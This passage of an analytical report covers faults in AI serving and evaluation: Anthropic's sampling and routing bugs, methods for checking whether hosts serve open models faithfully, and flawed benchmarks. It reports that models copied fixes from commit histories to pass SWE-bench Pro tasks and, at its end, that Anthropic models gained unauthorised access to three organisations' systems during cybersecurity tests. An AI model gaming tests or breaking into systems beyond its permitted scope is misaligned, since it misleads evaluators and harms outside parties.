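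The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault. For some batch sizes and model configurations, the approximate top-k operation returned completely wrong results and could lose the most probable token. Its design should make that impossible. Chern, Hechtman and colleagues (2022), in *TPU-KNN*, explain that the method divides the candidates among bins and keeps the largest in each. A token can therefore be lost only if its bin contains a more probable one. If the tokens fall into L bins at random, the chance of losing the token ranked j is

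1 − (1 − 1/L)^(j−1)

The chance of losing the most probable token is zero, however many bins there are. Suppose a program searches for the top 50 tokens with a target of finding 95% of them, the default in JAX, the Google library that provides the operation. Chern and colleagues' formula gives about 956 bins. The chance of losing a token is then about 0.1% for the second most probable and 5% for the fiftieth. Losing the fiftieth hardly matters, because the program would rarely have picked it.

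Losing the first matters a lot. The table uses invented probabilities for the five tokens that might follow "The capital of France is":

| Next token | Correct probability | Probability after the top token is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.92 | 0 |
| a | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| located | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Lyon | 0.01 | 0.125 |
| Marseille | 0.01 | 0.125 |

The program divides the missing 0.92 among the remaining tokens in proportion to their probabilities. The chance of "Lyon" rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 8, and at temperature zero the program picks "a" every time.

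Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user complaints that fitted the bug. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. The bug was hard to study because it could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before or after, and on whether debugging tools were on. During the investigation, the engineers found that an exact top-k operation no longer slowed the system as much as it once had. Anthropic now uses the exact version and does more of the surrounding arithmetic in 32 bits.

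### Why the usual checks missed all this

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics. Engineers also try the model themselves, and each change goes first to a small "canary" group of servers or users. These checks caught none of the faults in time.

Anthropic says one reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. In the example above, a model that has lost "Paris" may write "a city on the Seine called Paris" or "located in the north of the country, in Paris". A benchmark that grades only the final answer would probably mark both correct. Anthropic also admits it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

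Spot checks were unlikely to catch a rare fault. While the routing error affected 0.8% of requests, an engineer who tried 20 prompts would have had a 15% chance of sending at least one to a wrong server, and might have dismissed the poor answer as bad luck. Anthropic doesn't explain why the canaries missed the faults. A small canary group may never have produced the batch sizes that triggered the compiler fault. Testing the 29 August change on a few servers may not have shown its effect either, because the harm came from a routing error introduced more than three weeks earlier.

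Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. They limit when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't see the responses people were complaining about. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic knew that complaints were increasing but had no clear way to connect them to particular changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, it didn't immediately suspect that day's load-balancing change.

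Anthropic promised to develop evaluations that more reliably distinguish a working implementation from a broken one, to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users, and to build tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. It had already added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

InfoQ quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests. He noted that Anthropic's test program for the compiler bug only printed its results, and that the company's remedy was to rely even more on evaluations. His criticism is largely fair. Routing a request and finding the largest number in a list are ordinary programming tasks with known right answers, even though nobody can write down the correct response to every prompt. The engineers also had a reference to compare with, because their test program gave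 correct results on ordinary processors. But the compiler bug depended on the surrounding code, so a small test of the top-k operation alone could have missed it.

### What a qualified compiler's routines would have caught

Ferrocene, a compiler for the Rust programming language, shows what users of a qualified compiler can expect. Its maker, Ferrous Systems, lists a qualification for ISO 26262's most demanding safety level in the release announcement *Ferrocene 26.05.0*. With each release, customers can see which problems are known and which are fixed (Ferrous Systems, *Ferrocene 25.02.0*). The company also promises to fix any compiler bug a user finds or explain how to work around it (Ferrous Systems, *What is Ferrocene?*). In a talk about the compiler, Gilcher and Bovensiepen (2024) list the evidence qualification needs, including a specification, tests linked to it, and a development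 process that keeps the requirements met. One of the project's goals is to automatically maintain code that always passes every test.

A list of known compiler faults would not have helped Anthropic with the top-k bug, because apparently nobody had reported it. It might have helped with the rounding problem, but XLA was behaving as designed, so its developers might not have listed that behavior as a fault. A warning that the default setting can give two steps different versions of the same number could have helped Anthropic diagnose the problem sooner than eight months after the workaround.

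A list of its own could have been more useful to Anthropic. An entry for the December workaround would have recorded what the workaround protected against and what evidence would justify removing it.

A regression test, which checks that an old fault hasn't returned, would have had the best chance of catching the compiler error. To do so, it needed to check that the most probable token is never dropped, using production batch sizes and model configurations. It should compare probabilities instead of token names, because two tokens can tie after rounding and either could then correctly come first. A test that checked only whether the steps used the same precision would have passed after the August rewrite and made it look safe to remove the workaround.

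Repeating the test only after compiler updates wouldn't have been enough, because the bug was already in the compiler and a change in Anthropic's own code exposed it. But a tool is qualified for a stated use, and removing the workaround made Anthropic rely on the top-k operation in a new way. A rule that covered changes of use as well as new compiler versions would have triggered the test.

Even a good test might have missed a bug that disappears when engineers look for it. A permanent check in the serving program would be safer. For each token, the program could find the highest probability separately, compare it with the top-k result, and count the mismatches. Adding the check might change the compiled code enough to make the bug disappear, but it would then disappear for users too, because they would get the same version. The program would only need to store the count, so no engineer would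 have to read a conversation.

The stray characters came from a configuration Anthropic deployed, so compiler checks would probably have missed them. An equivalence test could have compared the model's probabilities with the optimisation on and off, under the exact release settings. The test would have needed many tokens because the fault was occasional. Anthropic's new check for unexpected characters should catch Thai characters in an English answer but would miss a wrong English word.

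A test of the routing code might have caught the original mistake, but the jump to 16% came from a routine change to a live system, so Anthropic needed to monitor the routing. It could have counted the short requests that reached the long-context servers and raised an alarm whenever the number was above zero. This would have exposed the error on 5 August without measuring answer quality. Detecting the error through the continuous quality evaluations that Anthropic promised would have been much harder, since at first fewer than one answer in a hundred was affected.

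### Complaints about Claude Code in 2026

In April 2026, after a new wave of complaints, Anthropic published another postmortem, this time about Claude Code. The application sends the model its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of its work, so it can make the model perform badly even when the serving stack works normally. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline in quality to three changes in the application and related products, and reports that the API was unaffected.

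On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. The model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and internal tests suggested that medium effort made it only slightly less capable. Users disagreed, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

The second change, on 26 March, was meant to make it cheaper to resume a session after a break of more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, when the user returned, but a bug made it do so again on every later turn. The model gradually lost the record of why it had taken earlier actions, and it became forgetful and repetitive. The requests also stopped matching the saved copies that make repeated calls cheaper, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

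On 16 April, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with an instruction to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless a task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 later dropped by 3% on one of a broader set of evaluations, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, around the time of the first change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) says they lasted six weeks, while Willison's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) mentions complaints over the past two months. If Willison is right, some of them predate 4 March and must have had another cause.

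*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic executives first attributed Claude Code's problems to deliberate changes meant to reduce delays and respond to feedback about token use. Some customers suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and rationing it. Anthropic acknowledged to Nolan that demand had stretched its systems, but said the problems had specific technical causes.

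Outside measurements of the damage differ. According to Nolan, the head of the security company TrustedSec said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, far more than the 3% in Anthropic's evaluation. Another security company, Veracode, found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. That one-point difference is little evidence that the model itself had become worse.

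Anthropic's promises from September 2025 addressed some of these problems. It had promised evaluations that were better at detecting broken implementations, but the ones it ran before release did not detect the harm from the word limits. It had also promised continuous testing in production, but this might not have caught the deletion bug unless a test session sat idle for over an hour and then continued for several turns. Although Anthropic had promised better tools for investigating complaints, it again found early reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and took more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the deletion bug.

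The change in reasoning effort was a specification error, like the GPT-4o reward, so qualification would not have prevented it. The deletion bug is a better argument for qualification. The requirement was to delete the old reasoning once, so a test could resume an idle session, continue for three turns, and check that new reasoning accumulated. A test that stopped after the first turn would have missed the bug. Anthropic writes that the faulty code got through human and automated reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole program and use by its own staff.

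Staff use failed to reveal the bug partly because many employees weren't using the same version of the program as customers. An internal experiment with message handling made the bug harder to reproduce, and a separate change to how Claude Code displays reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Aviation's tool rules require evidence from the environment where a tool will run, even at the least demanding qualification level. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version. It will also run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's standing instructions, and more gradually introduce changes that might reduce quality.

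Anthropic also tested whether its automated code reviewer could have caught the deletion bug. Given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. The result is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew which change was faulty, and the postmortem doesn't report how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

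## Testing whether different hosts serve the same open model correctly

Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, so in August 2025 its customers could not compare the answers they were getting with those from a correctly working copy. The developer of an open model publishes the weights, and many companies (hosts) run them and sell access, so users can send two hosts the same questions and compare the answers. If both hosts run the same weights with the same settings and one gives clearly worse answers, the cause is probably in that host's serving stack.

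### Tool calls on Kimi K2

The Chinese company Moonshot AI found that its open model Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across hosts and that customers had no easy way to check. The company's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) describes the open-source test it built in response.

The test covers tool calls, in which a model writes the name and inputs of an outside program, such as a web search, in a fixed format so that the program can be run. A script replays prepared conversations to the host and compares the results with a recording from Moonshot's own API. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the manual for a version with 2,000 conversations, lists two main measures. One is the share of tool calls whose inputs fit the declared format. The other is how often the host's model calls a tool in the same conversations as the official one. This second measure is scored as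 F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the host's calls that the official API also made, and R is the share of the official calls that the host also made. The rough pass mark for the Kimi K2 Thinking model is 0.73, presumably below 1 because the model's output is partly random and even a perfect copy would sometimes call tools in different conversations.

Early results varied widely. SourcePulse's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a third-party summary of the project, gives similarity scores from 99.26% down to 48.93%.

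vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces the causes of one bad result. A developer ran Kimi K2 on vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models. In 4,000 requests, Moonshot's official API made 1,286 valid tool calls and vLLM made 218. vLLM attempted only 248 calls, so even if all of them had matched Moonshot's, its F1 score could not have exceeded 2 × 248 / (248 + 1,286), or 0.32.

The worst fault was that vLLM left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text. For security, vLLM passed on only the options that the model's formatting function named explicitly, and Kimi's function accepted the option for adding this marker without naming it. vLLM also turned empty messages into lists, which Kimi's template then printed into the prompt in programming notation. It also discarded some usable tool calls because their labels lacked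 an expected prefix.

After the fixes, the F1 score rose to 0.836 and the number of valid calls to 1,007 (the post's text gives 971). Another 318 calls failed the format check. The developer found that the model sometimes called tools that weren't available in the conversation. Moonshot's API prevents this with a program that restricts which tokens the model can choose. The API also corrects badly formed labels in earlier messages. Neither feature is part of the weights, so a host could run the published model correctly and still score worse than Moonshot.

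None of these faults was in the neural network's arithmetic. A given conversation should always produce the same sequence of input tokens, so a host can compare its sequence with a reference and require an exact match. This comparison would have exposed the first two faults without a benchmark, and running the parser on recorded tool calls could have exposed the third. Validation under ISO 26262 would call for tests like these.

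Many other hosts had used the wrong settings. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users reported to misuse of the settings that control how the model picks tokens. Moonshot's own API now enforces the correct settings when the model is reasoning. When it released Kimi K2.6, the company expanded its test to six checks, which also cover settings, images, long mathematical answers and programming. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot now works with the developers of vLLM and similar programs to fix faults in the programs themselves, and gives hosts early access to new models so they can test them before customers use them.

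OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosts, has also started using such measurements to choose hosts. *Provider Variance* (Clark, 2025) announced an option that sends tool-calling requests only to hosts with measurably better results, at first from a static list. OpenRouter's *Auto Exacto* describes a later version that re-evaluates hosts about every five minutes, and reports that hosts differ most just after a model's launch, when demand is highest.

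Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it is grading its competitors against its own service. The newsletter in which Moonshot AI added Kimi K2 Thinking to the test also advertised the official API's advantage in tool calls. This conflict of interest is a reason for others to run the test. But at least one competitor says it has met the standard. Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap* claims, based on the company's own testing, that its version of Kimi K2.5 matched the official API on the verifier.

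### Eleven hosts and a mathematics competition

*Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports a comparison of hosts serving gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran the 30 questions of the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, 32 times on each host. Most hosts had a median score of 93.3%, or 28 correct answers. Groq scored 86.7%, Amazon 83.3%, Microsoft's Azure 80.0% and CompactifAI 36.7%.

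CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, so its score probably reflects a deliberate choice, although the company claimed in its advertising that the models kept their accuracy. Azure's score came from a bug. Its old version of vLLM ignored the reasoning effort setting, so requests for high effort ran at medium. A Microsoft employee confirmed the cause, and within days Azure and Groq both scored 93.3%. Amazon's score had fallen to 80.0%, and Willison had seen no explanation.

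The benchmark was good at exposing large faults like these, but it could miss a small one, because a median score over 30 questions can hardly change by less than one question, or 3.3 points.

### The number of answers a benchmark needs

Suppose a fault ruins 0.8% of requests, the share of Claude Sonnet 4 requests that Anthropic's routing error affected at first. If a healthy system passes 80% of the questions and a ruined answer always fails, the pass rate falls to 0.992 × 80%, or 79.36%. To detect the difference, a tester needs this many answers from each system:

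n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The formula gives 7.85 × (0.1600 + 0.1638) / 0.0064², or about 62,000. The last column of the table shows the small number of requests needed to encounter the fault just once.

| Requests ruined | Pass rate | Answers needed from each system | Requests for an 80% chance of meeting the fault |
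|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 79.92% | 3.9 million | 1,609 |
| 0.8% | 79.36% | 62,000 | 201 |
| 5% | 76.0% | 1,680 | 32 |
| 16% | 67.2% | 180 | 10 |

Detecting a fault one-eighth as common takes roughly 64 times as many answers, because the formula for sample size divides by the square of the drop in the pass rate. Artificial Analysis collected 960 answers per host, enough to detect a drop of about three points in the average but far too few to detect a drop of 0.64 points.

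Sending both systems the same questions helps because neither can then get an easier set by chance. Suppose the model always gets 70% of the questions right, always gets 10% wrong, and gets the other 20% right half the time. The pass rate is still 80%, but about 20,000 answers from each system would be enough. That is still a lot of testing for one host on one day, and real faults often damage an answer without making it wrong.

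### Comparing probabilities token by token

A benchmark reduces a long answer to a pass or a fail, and much of the variation between answers comes from the model's random choice of words. Comparing probabilities removes that randomness. The tester asks the host for an answer and the probability its model gave each token. The tester then feeds the prompt and the same answer to a reference implementation, a trusted copy of the model, which computes its own probability for each token. The two lists should agree apart from rounding, and a 500-token answer gives 500 comparisons.

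If a token's probability is 0.600 on the host and 0.598 on the reference, rounding could explain the gap. If the probability on the reference is 0.35, and many other tokens show similar gaps, the host is computing something different from the reference, even if its answer is correct. A single prompt may therefore be enough to detect a fault that affects every request.

When the fault affects 0.8% of requests, the tester needs to encounter it only once, provided a ruined answer clearly stands out. The chance of finding one is 80% with 201 requests, about 300 times fewer than the benchmark needs from each system. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, however, the limit for a single answer has to be strict enough that a healthy answer exceeds it only about once in 4,000 times.

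This efficiency depends on access to probabilities, which many hosts don't return. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested six third-party hosts of DeepSeek models and could make this kind of comparison with only two. The tester also needs either the weights and the hardware to run them, or an official API that will score text supplied by the user. Wu and colleagues note that the smallest recommended setup for Kimi K2 with long inputs takes 16 GPUs. For a closed model such as Claude, usually only the developer can provide the reference.

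A host can also report correct probabilities but return a wrong answer. Anthropic's compiler fault was in the step that picks a token, after Claude had computed its probabilities. A host with such a fault could correctly report a probability of 0.92 for "Paris" and never write "Paris". To catch this, a tester has to check how probable the returned tokens are under the reference.

Wu and colleagues do this using only the host's text. For each token y, they compute

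e = −log p(y) − H(p)

where p is the reference's probability distribution and H(p) is its entropy, the average value of −log p(y) when tokens really come from p. Suppose the reference gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. Picking the first gives 0.105, picking the second gives 2.303, and the long-run average is 0.325, which is the entropy. On a correct host e therefore averages zero. On a host that always lost the top token, it would be 1.98 every time.

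The team averaged e over 500 tokens and repeated this 20 times for each host. The largest deviation was 0.060 for DigitalOcean, compared with 0.035 for the official service tested against itself. The twenty runs took 10,000 calls to the reference per host, but they are still too few to estimate how often severe deviations happen. The test can also miss errors when a host's output is wrong but more predictable, because the two effects can cancel out.

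### Two-sample tests on the text

A tester with no access to probabilities can collect many answers from two systems and ask whether they could have come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced this approach for language models. They send the same prompts to the host and to the reference, several times each, and count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character. From these counts they estimate

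distance = (average match within the reference's answers) + (average match within the host's answers) − 2 × (average match between the two sets)

Suppose the reference answers a question "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, while the host gives each answer half the time. For simplicity, we compare whole answers. Two reference answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. Two host answers match with probability 0.50, and so do a reference answer and a host answer. The distance is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50, or 0.18. It would be zero if the two distributions were identical.

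Small samples rarely give a distance of exactly zero, even when the systems are identical, so the tester needs to know how large a distance chance could produce. The tester can estimate this by shuffling the answers between the two sets many times and recomputing the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the systems differ.

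Gao and colleagues first tried the method on models they altered themselves, by storing the weights at lower precision or adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

They then tested 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024, covering four Llama models at nine companies. Eleven differed from Meta's published weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Only two companies disclosed optimisations that would change the output. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses his role and reports that Together didn't see the results before publication.

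The method detects constant faults well but rare ones badly. The distance is squared, so if 0.8% of a host's answers come from a broken system and the rest are fine, the distance is only 0.008², or 0.000064, times what it would be if every answer came from the broken system. A test using a few hundred answers would almost certainly miss the fault.

Mild compression is also hard to detect. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares a newer test with two others, and none of the three could reliably detect 8-bit versions of two of the models it studied. *KBF* (2026), which uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, found differences from the reference at three of five hosts of the open model GLM-4.7. The weakest result had a p-value of 0.035, which isn't convincing after five tests. The other two differences were at hosts running 4-bit versions and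 would remain significant after correcting for the number of tests.

Other methods save money by requesting only one token at a time. Wu and colleagues sent each DeepSeek host 600 such requests, spread over 12 fixed prompts, and compared the answers with the reference's probabilities. The official service passed, and all six third-party hosts failed. The average divergence from the reference ranged from 0.12 to 0.57. A divergence of 0.12 is equivalent to a 50–50 choice becoming 74–26, and 0.57 to one becoming about 97–3.

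One-token requests are also cheap enough for constant monitoring. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 endpoints over more than four months, comparing each endpoint's recent probabilities with its earlier ones. The checks found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open models. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) extends this approach to endpoints that return only text. Comparing an endpoint with its own earlier outputs doesn't require a reference, but it can't reveal a fault that was there from the start.

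None of these tests identifies the cause of a difference. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes an endpoint sold as Kimi K2.5 whose one-word answers matched those of the older Kimi K2. When the researchers turned off reasoning on other K2.5 endpoints, the ones that returned one-word answers also matched Kimi K2. The host may therefore have been serving Kimi K2, or Kimi K2.5 with reasoning turned off.

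### How much difference to allow

Two hosts that both serve a model correctly will almost never produce identical probabilities, because different chips and programs add numbers in different orders and round differently. With enough data, any test for exact equality will fail every host. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by accepting a host if it matched either the 32-bit or the 16-bit version of the weights. That was a judgement about what customers should accept, and others might reasonably accept 8-bit weights too.

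A tester who has chosen a tolerance can require evidence that the host is within it, so a small test that finds no difference doesn't count as a pass. Suppose customers will accept a pass rate up to one point below the reference's 80%. If the host's true pass rate equals the reference's, the tester needs about 20,000 answers from each system to have an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% level, that the host is within this tolerance. A two-point tolerance requires only about 5,000.

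For probabilities, developers can base the limit on measurements. They could run the model on several kinds of hardware they trust, record how much the results vary, and set the limit above that variation but below the effect of known faults, much as Amazon's engineers did for training software. *DiFR* (2025) suggests that each model needs its own limit. Changing the GPU or the serving program made little difference to the scores for two 8-billion-weight models. It made a substantial difference for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only part of its network for each token, although the method could still clearly detect 4-bit weights.

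A sensible standard would limit both the average gap and the share of answers with a large gap, because an average alone can hide serious errors. If 0.8% of answers are badly wrong, with an average gap of 1.0 per token, and the others are perfect, the overall average is only 0.008, which could easily be mistaken for rounding error. Some things, such as the input tokens and the customer's chosen settings, should match exactly.

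The hardest part is deciding how much a measured difference matters. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between their distance measure and differences in programming scores. Wu and colleagues found little relation between their measures and accuracy on difficult science questions. DigitalOcean's success rate on computer tasks fell from 82.6% for the quarter of tasks with the least model output to 13.6% for the quarter with the most, and the team suggests that rare severe errors do more harm over a long task. But long tasks are usually harder on any host, and DigitalOcean's gap to the comparison host didn't grow steadily with task length.

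The model's developer can best set the tolerance, because it knows how the model should behave and can publish reference outputs before hosts launch. OpenAI did part of this for gpt-oss. Its *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* provides reference code and a tool-calling test on which a good host should have no invalid requests and score above 90%. For full confidence, it also recommends benchmark results "similar" to OpenAI's, but it doesn't define "similar".

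A developer that sells its own service has a reason to set a limit that rival hosts will fail to meet, and a host has a reason to ask for a loose one. It might be fairest if the developer proposed the limit, with supporting measurements, and an independent tester applied it to every host, including the developer's own service. A customer with a critical use may still need a tighter limit, just as the user of a tool, not its vendor, is responsible for qualifying it.

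### Faults that outside tests miss

A tester who sends one request at a time when traffic is low may never trigger a fault that occurs only under heavy load or in large batches, like the compiler fault in Claude's serving code. Hourly checks are better, but any one check has only a 1 in 24 chance of catching a fault that lasts an hour each day. Sending more requests doesn't help if routing is sticky and all 201 requests from one account go to the same healthy server, while another customer could be getting bad answers all day. The calculation assumes that each request has an independent chance of reaching the fault, so the tester would have to spread requests over different accounts, regions and times.

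Most of the cheap tests also use short text prompts, so a host can pass them and still mishandle images, long documents or tool calls. If the reference has the same bug as the host, which is quite possible when both use vLLM, comparing their outputs won't reveal it.

A dishonest host can go further by recognising the test prompts and sending only those to the correct model. Wu and colleagues warn that keeping the prompts secret only delays this, because the host sees each one when it arrives. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial resellers of commercial models, cautions that even without such tricks, passing the test doesn't prove that a host serves the model faithfully, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

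Hosts can test much of this themselves. They can replay a small sample of live answers through a reference copy with the same settings and record only how much the results differ. This would cover real batches and busy hours without exposing customers' conversations. But it would take extra computing time, and customers would have to trust the host to report what it found.

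## Evaluation software that misreported results or ran with the wrong settings

Like a verification tool in aviation, an evaluation harness can miss a fault, though it can't put one into a model's weights. Companies rely on its scores when they decide what to release. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives this as a reason to check benchmarks, since flawed ones can misrepresent a safety case.

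Whether a score that is too low does harm depends on how the company uses it. If a company adds safeguards only when a model solves more than half of a set of hacking tasks, a harness that rejects correct solutions could make a dangerous model look harmless. On a test of honesty, a harness that rejects honest answers would make the model look worse than it is, and the company would probably lose only some time.

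### A penalty in METR's curve fit

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which it expects the model to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled human needs to complete the task. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in this calculation, reducing its estimates for recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

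Each model attempts about 230 tasks several times. METR then fits a curve for the probability of success on a task of length t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The program should have chosen the h and β that make the observed results most likely, but it also subtracted a penalty that grew with β², which biased the fit toward flatter curves.

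Suppose a strong model solves 80% of two-hour tasks, and the suite has few longer tasks to constrain the curve. With β at 1, the model's horizon is 8 hours. If the penalty lowers β to 0.9 and the curve still passes through the same point, the horizon rises to 9.3 hours. For a weak model that solves 20% of half-hour tasks, the same change lowers the horizon from 7.5 minutes to 6.4. The mistake therefore raised the horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, which made progress look slightly faster than it was.

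METR calls this a modelling mistake, and by METR's own description of the method, it was an error in the analysis code. Somebody presumably chose the penalty's strength, though, so the setting may once have been deliberate. METR kept the penalty but made it 10,000 times weaker.

A test with a known answer could have exposed the mistake. A programmer would invent results for a model with a horizon of, say, eight hours, run the analysis, and check that it returns eight. One invented dataset wouldn't be enough, because METR's confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction. Averaging over 40 datasets would reduce the standard error to about 6%, which would make a 20% bias clear. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the analysis code and raw data, so outsiders could run such a test.

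Legitimate choices of method can change the result more than this error did. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell by 40%, from almost 12 hours to just over 7. The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain, because when METR (2026) introduced its current suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

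Better answers can lower a model's score under METR's method, and this weakness remains after the correction. When METR counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 at tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve.

### Flawed questions in two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model reads a problem description and changes the code, and the harness runs tests that the model hasn't seen. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of these had serious flaws.

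Many of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions. One imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a working fix that used any other name failed. Another checked fixes for three bugs, though the description covered only one.

These bad test items made scores too low. The 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%. But OpenAI also found a bias that raised scores. Every model it examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which is worth 6.2 points. At this level, scores may depend as much on a model's training data as on its skill.

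OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement in February and withdrew the recommendation in July. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents and a researcher then judged 200 of these broken, while software engineers, with five reviewing each task, identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1% of the benchmark. Most of the flaws OpenAI lists would lower scores, but tests that check too little raise them. The engineers named such tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

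A score of 80.3% means that the best model passed about 587 tasks. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks were sound, so the model passed at least 105 that they considered broken. Even if those included all 69 or so tasks with overly lenient tests, the model passed at least 36 that they considered broken for other reasons. It may have guessed what the hidden tests required, remembered the fix or found it somewhere. The engineers may also have been too strict. They reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged. Including a few sound tasks would have shown how often they called a sound task broken.

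Models apparently often retrieved the fix for a coding task. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes. Hyrax (2026) describes an experiment by Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, in which Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of the tasks it solved at its highest setting. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The test environment's original settings had therefore added about 14 points, regardless of the quality of the questions.

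### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published both scores on the same day.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The two best scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, but this explains little of the gap, because at maximum effort Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter.

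Both scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, and the adapter to find out what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The Standard score understates what customers can get from Astra, while the adapter score depends on OpenAI's software as well as the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported the same effect in July for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from the higher number, but ARC Prize's own runs on Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

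The mistake was in how people quoted the results. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW acknowledges making this comparison in its own coverage. With the Standard harness, which produced Sol's 7.8%, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large increase.

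Tool qualification would require a team to state what the harness is for. The Standard harness works for ranking models, but it would be a poor choice for deciding whether a model is dangerous, because an attacker would turn on every setting that helps.

### Test environments with an open internet connection

A harness for cybersecurity tests runs programs that try to break into computers, so a wrong setting can harm outsiders as well as distort a score. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Irregular, an outside testing company, had built the test environments. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

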